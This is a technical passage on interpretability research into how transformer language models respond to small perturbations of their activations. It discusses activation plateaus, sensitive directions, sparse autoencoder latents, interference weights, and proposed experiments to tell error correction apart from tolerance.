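The third architectural explanation is growth of the residual stream, but this alone cannot produce a plateau. In many transformers, the length of the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially with depth, by a few per cent per layer. At 4.5% per layer, an early disturbance would shrink to about a fifth of its relative size over 34 layers. Large and small disturbances would shrink by the same factor, so the response would still be linear, and explaining the abrupt jump would also require a nonlinear step.

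Self-repair is a different effect from correcting interference. When researchers delete the output of a component, such as an attention head, later components partly replace the missing signal, often from another source. Correcting interference means removing something extra while keeping the signal. A model could have backup components for an important task and still be unable to remove small errors from its features.

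### Sensitive directions and sparse autoencoders

If a model suppresses interference, disturbances along its features should change the output sooner than random ones. Nobody knows the feature directions of a large model, so Heimersheim and Mendel instead used the direction from one real activation to another, assuming that two activations differ in only a few hundred features. Disturbances along these directions did change the output sooner than random ones.

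The choice of random directions was crucial. GPT-2 is much less sensitive to directions drawn uniformly than to random directions with the covariance of real activations. Compared with uniform directions, GPT-2 therefore seems unusually sensitive to any candidate feature, even one that only points along directions in which activations often vary.

The same problem affected research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns many directions, called latents, and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that the approximation errors disturbed a model's predictions unusually strongly compared with perturbations in uniformly random directions.

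Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a better baseline and found that the errors no longer had an abnormally large effect. A baseline can mislead if it uses the direction from the current activation to another vector, because that direction includes the negative of the current activation. Moving along it weakens the features already present as well as adding new ones. According to the forum version of the paper, directions with this component change the output more on average. The improved baselines avoid it by using the difference between two other activations.

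After this work, Heimersheim wrote in a note added to the 2024 report that he had become less confident in its results on sensitive directions. The baseline may explain much of the difference. In the note, he did not withdraw the evidence for plateaus, which came from applying the same kind of disturbance to real and artificial activations.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that SAE latents had a greater effect on the output when the SAE used fewer latents per activation. Latents from SAEs trained end to end, with the model's output as part of the objective, had no stronger effect than those from ordinary SAEs.

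*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-2 treats artificial activations built from SAE latents like real ones. Simple sums of latents did not resemble real activations well. Activations that also copied the statistical and geometric relations between latents came closer, but they still had no plateaus like those around real activations.

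If latents were the features that the model corrects, a realistic combination of them should lie on a plateau. Either the latents are not the right features, or the model depends on relations between features that the artificial activations lacked. The second possibility would support the view that plateaus surround familiar texts rather than every sparse combination of features.

### Tests on larger models

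All of these experiments used versions of GPT-2 or other small models. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) tested three newer models, Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, with up to about nine billion parameters. It used contrastive directions as candidate features. To find the direction from English to Mandarin, for example, it subtracted the average activation on thirty English prompts from the average on their Mandarin counterparts. It did the same for Python and Haskell code and for male and female subjects.

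The plateaus reappeared in all three models. Rotations in contrastive directions left the plateaus at much smaller angles than rotations in random directions, even though the random directions were differences between real activations. The result held when the researchers let the vector's length change, measured the KL divergence or the angle between late activations instead of the distance between them, or applied the disturbance at the eighth layer instead of the second.

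One of the researchers reports in a reply to a comment that Qwen's output began to change at about the same rotation at which its late activations began to react. At about 20°, around 80% of the tokens it produced were Mandarin.

In this experiment, SAE latents behaved much like random directions. The researchers take this as evidence that SAEs do not find the features the model uses in its computation. They also leave open whether error correction or another form of robustness causes the plateaus. The clustering explanation can account for the early response, because moving from English towards Mandarin leads to another group of familiar texts, while most random moves do not.

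*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tests more specifically whether a model reacts more to a pure feature direction than to a mixture of two. The researchers rotated activations towards one direction, another, and mixtures of both. For each, they recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer first exceeded a fixed threshold, using the median over a set of five-token texts.

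Let u₁ be the part of the disturbance along the first direction, divided by the amount that ends the plateau when that direction is used alone, and let u₂ be the same for the second direction. The researchers fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve

u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the edge is a circle in these units, and only the overall size of the disturbance matters. If p is very large, the edge approaches a square, and the plateau ends only when one of the two parts reaches its own threshold. An even mixture then has to be √2 times as large as a pure disturbance, or about 41% larger, to end the plateau. In general, the factor is 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which gives the last column of the table.

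| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra size needed by an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. The contrastive result, based on 318 pairs of directions in Gemma, also held in five other models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. As the researchers rotated the candidate directions away from their original positions, p fell steadily to 2, as it did in a toy model with known features.

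The value of 2 is a natural baseline because any smooth network responds almost linearly to a small enough disturbance. If the later effects of the two directions are at right angles, the squared response to a mixture is then the sum of the squared responses to its parts. A value above 2 therefore suggests a nonlinear step that favours the pure directions. For one pair, a linear response could also explain the result. If the later effects of its two directions had a correlation of −0.11, an even mixture would have to be 6% larger to produce the same response. But such correlations should be positive about as often as negative, and the median for the contrastive pairs, 2.30, is well above 2.

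The evidence for a preference is fairly good, but the preference is small. The extra size of 6% is much closer to the 0% expected if the response depended only on size than to the 41% expected from independent thresholds. Giving each feature its own two-ReLU step, like the one that protects the on-indicators in the hand-coded rotation network, would come close to independent thresholds. Contrastive directions may only approximate the true features, which would lower the measured value.

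The results for SAE latents are compatible with the earlier ones. *Finding features in transformers* measured how soon a latent ends the plateau. The newer test divides this out and measures only whether a mixture has to be larger than its parts, so a direction can have a long plateau and still have a p above 2. The newer test also selected latents differently, using those most active across a large sample of texts.

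*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* describes its result as the first evidence for computation in superposition outside toy models, while acknowledging that it cannot show such computation directly. The weak point is the inference from thresholds to superposition, because the test compared 33 contrastive directions in a model with thousands of dimensions, so each direction could have its own dimension and threshold. The researchers also found that searching for directions with a high p turns up some that do not otherwise behave like features, so a high p may be necessary for a feature but is not sufficient.

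### Interference that training leaves in place

A network does not have to correct interference that does little harm. It could leave the errors uncorrected if its margins are wide enough to tolerate them, or if they raise the loss only slightly. Researchers at Anthropic have looked for such errors in a network's weights instead of its activations.

When one feature writes to the residual stream and another reads from it, the overlap between their two directions acts as a connection between the features, called a virtual weight. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, unrelated features are connected too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these unwanted connections interference weights.

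One toy model was trained to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. Its useful virtual weights connect each feature to itself, and the rest are interference. In a second copy trained from a different random start, the useful weights were also large, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first copy. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so removing the small ones would not separate them.

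The note gives two definitions of interference. The first is based on comparing the virtual weights with those an ideal model without superposition would have. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Both take too much compute to apply to every weight in a large model. Olah and colleagues present all their claims with low confidence and ask readers to treat the note like early results at a lab meeting.

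In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model has a width of 256, 2.9 million parameters and no layer normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a wider and sparser substitute with 4,096 features, and added back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed. They then wrote out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million virtual weights in total.

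They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it, whether for better or worse. For a weight of size w that feeds the logit of a token with probability P, it is

½ w² P(1 − P),

averaged over the text and counting only the places where the weight's source is active. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value.

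The formula shows that a large error in a token's logit can be harmless if the token is improbable. A weight of 1 has an effect of 0.125 if the token's probability is 0.5, but only 0.0000005 if the probability is one in a million. The model can tolerate such errors because of the softmax, which complicated the plateau experiments.

One example is the token "IN" near the end of ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits raises the score of "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can only make predictions worse. But other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" so much that the weight has about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective weights from "IN".

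This pattern is common. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection, the top helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Turner and colleagues conclude that there is little pressure during training to remove weights whose effects barely reach the output.

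However, in a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were helpful on average, 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about one thirteenth of the total benefit. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the harm comes to about 0.5 nats, compared with a loss of 3.38 on new text. This estimate is rough because the effects of separate weights do not simply add up and sampling noise makes some neutral weights look harmful.

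Turner and colleagues doubt that their list of features is the best one. Some transcoder features still respond to several unrelated things, and even after ineffective weights are removed, the number of helpful weights exceeds the number of parameters in the original model. With better features, some weights that now look like interference might turn out to be useful, and some that look useful might turn out to be interference. The "utions" example is more reliable than most because it connects two tokens directly and does not depend on the transcoder.

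The study shows that the model tolerates interference, but the model had little opportunity to correct it because it has no later layer that could restore a value. The model does contain a cancellation of the kind that correction in a residual stream would need. One feature receives misleading input about a token's position both directly and through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant sum. Nothing suggests that the model learned this cancellation in order to remove interference, but it shows that training can produce one.

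Some evidence hints that larger models also tolerate interference. Turner and colleagues recall earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Such a connection causes no error on ordinary text, so it needs no correction there, but it could still cause errors on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

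### An experiment to separate correction from tolerance

Correction and tolerance both protect a model's predictions, so an experiment has to track the disturbance itself to distinguish them. Researchers could extend the two-layer test suggested for toy models to a small transformer with about twenty layers and known features. They could simulate interference by adding weak traces of many absent features to the residual stream. For comparison, they could add a disturbance of the same length in a random direction and another along a single feature's direction.

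To test for correction, researchers would add small errors to features in the residual stream, read off those features at every later layer, and compare the remaining error with the amount originally added, in the same units. If the network corrects interference, small errors should shrink in absolute terms, and the MLPs' outputs should contain the negatives of those errors. If it tolerates interference, the errors should remain in the stream while the predictions stay the same. Measuring only the network's output, or only the error relative to the growing residual stream vector, cannot distinguish these cases.

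The researchers could then repeat the run with the same disturbance but replace the outputs of the later MLPs with those from an undisturbed run, so that the MLPs can't respond to the disturbance. If the MLPs had been correcting it, the errors in the later read-offs would grow. If they had been unaffected by it or passing it on, the errors would stay the same or shrink.

Another test for correction would be to disturb the network repeatedly. Suppose the network can tolerate an error of 0.25 in a read-off, and researchers add an independent error of 0.1 at each of 16 layers. Without correction, these errors add up to about √16 × 0.1, or 0.4, and the network starts to fail. With correction after every layer, the error stays near 0.1. A single disturbance of 0.1 would be harmless in both cases.

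None of these measurements would rule out the clustering explanation, because a network might restore familiar activations in order to treat similar inputs alike, regardless of superposition. To test this, the researchers would need to train a second network on the same task, wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Both networks should remove small errors to a similar degree if clustering explains the restoration, but the narrow network should remove them much more strongly if interference is the cause.
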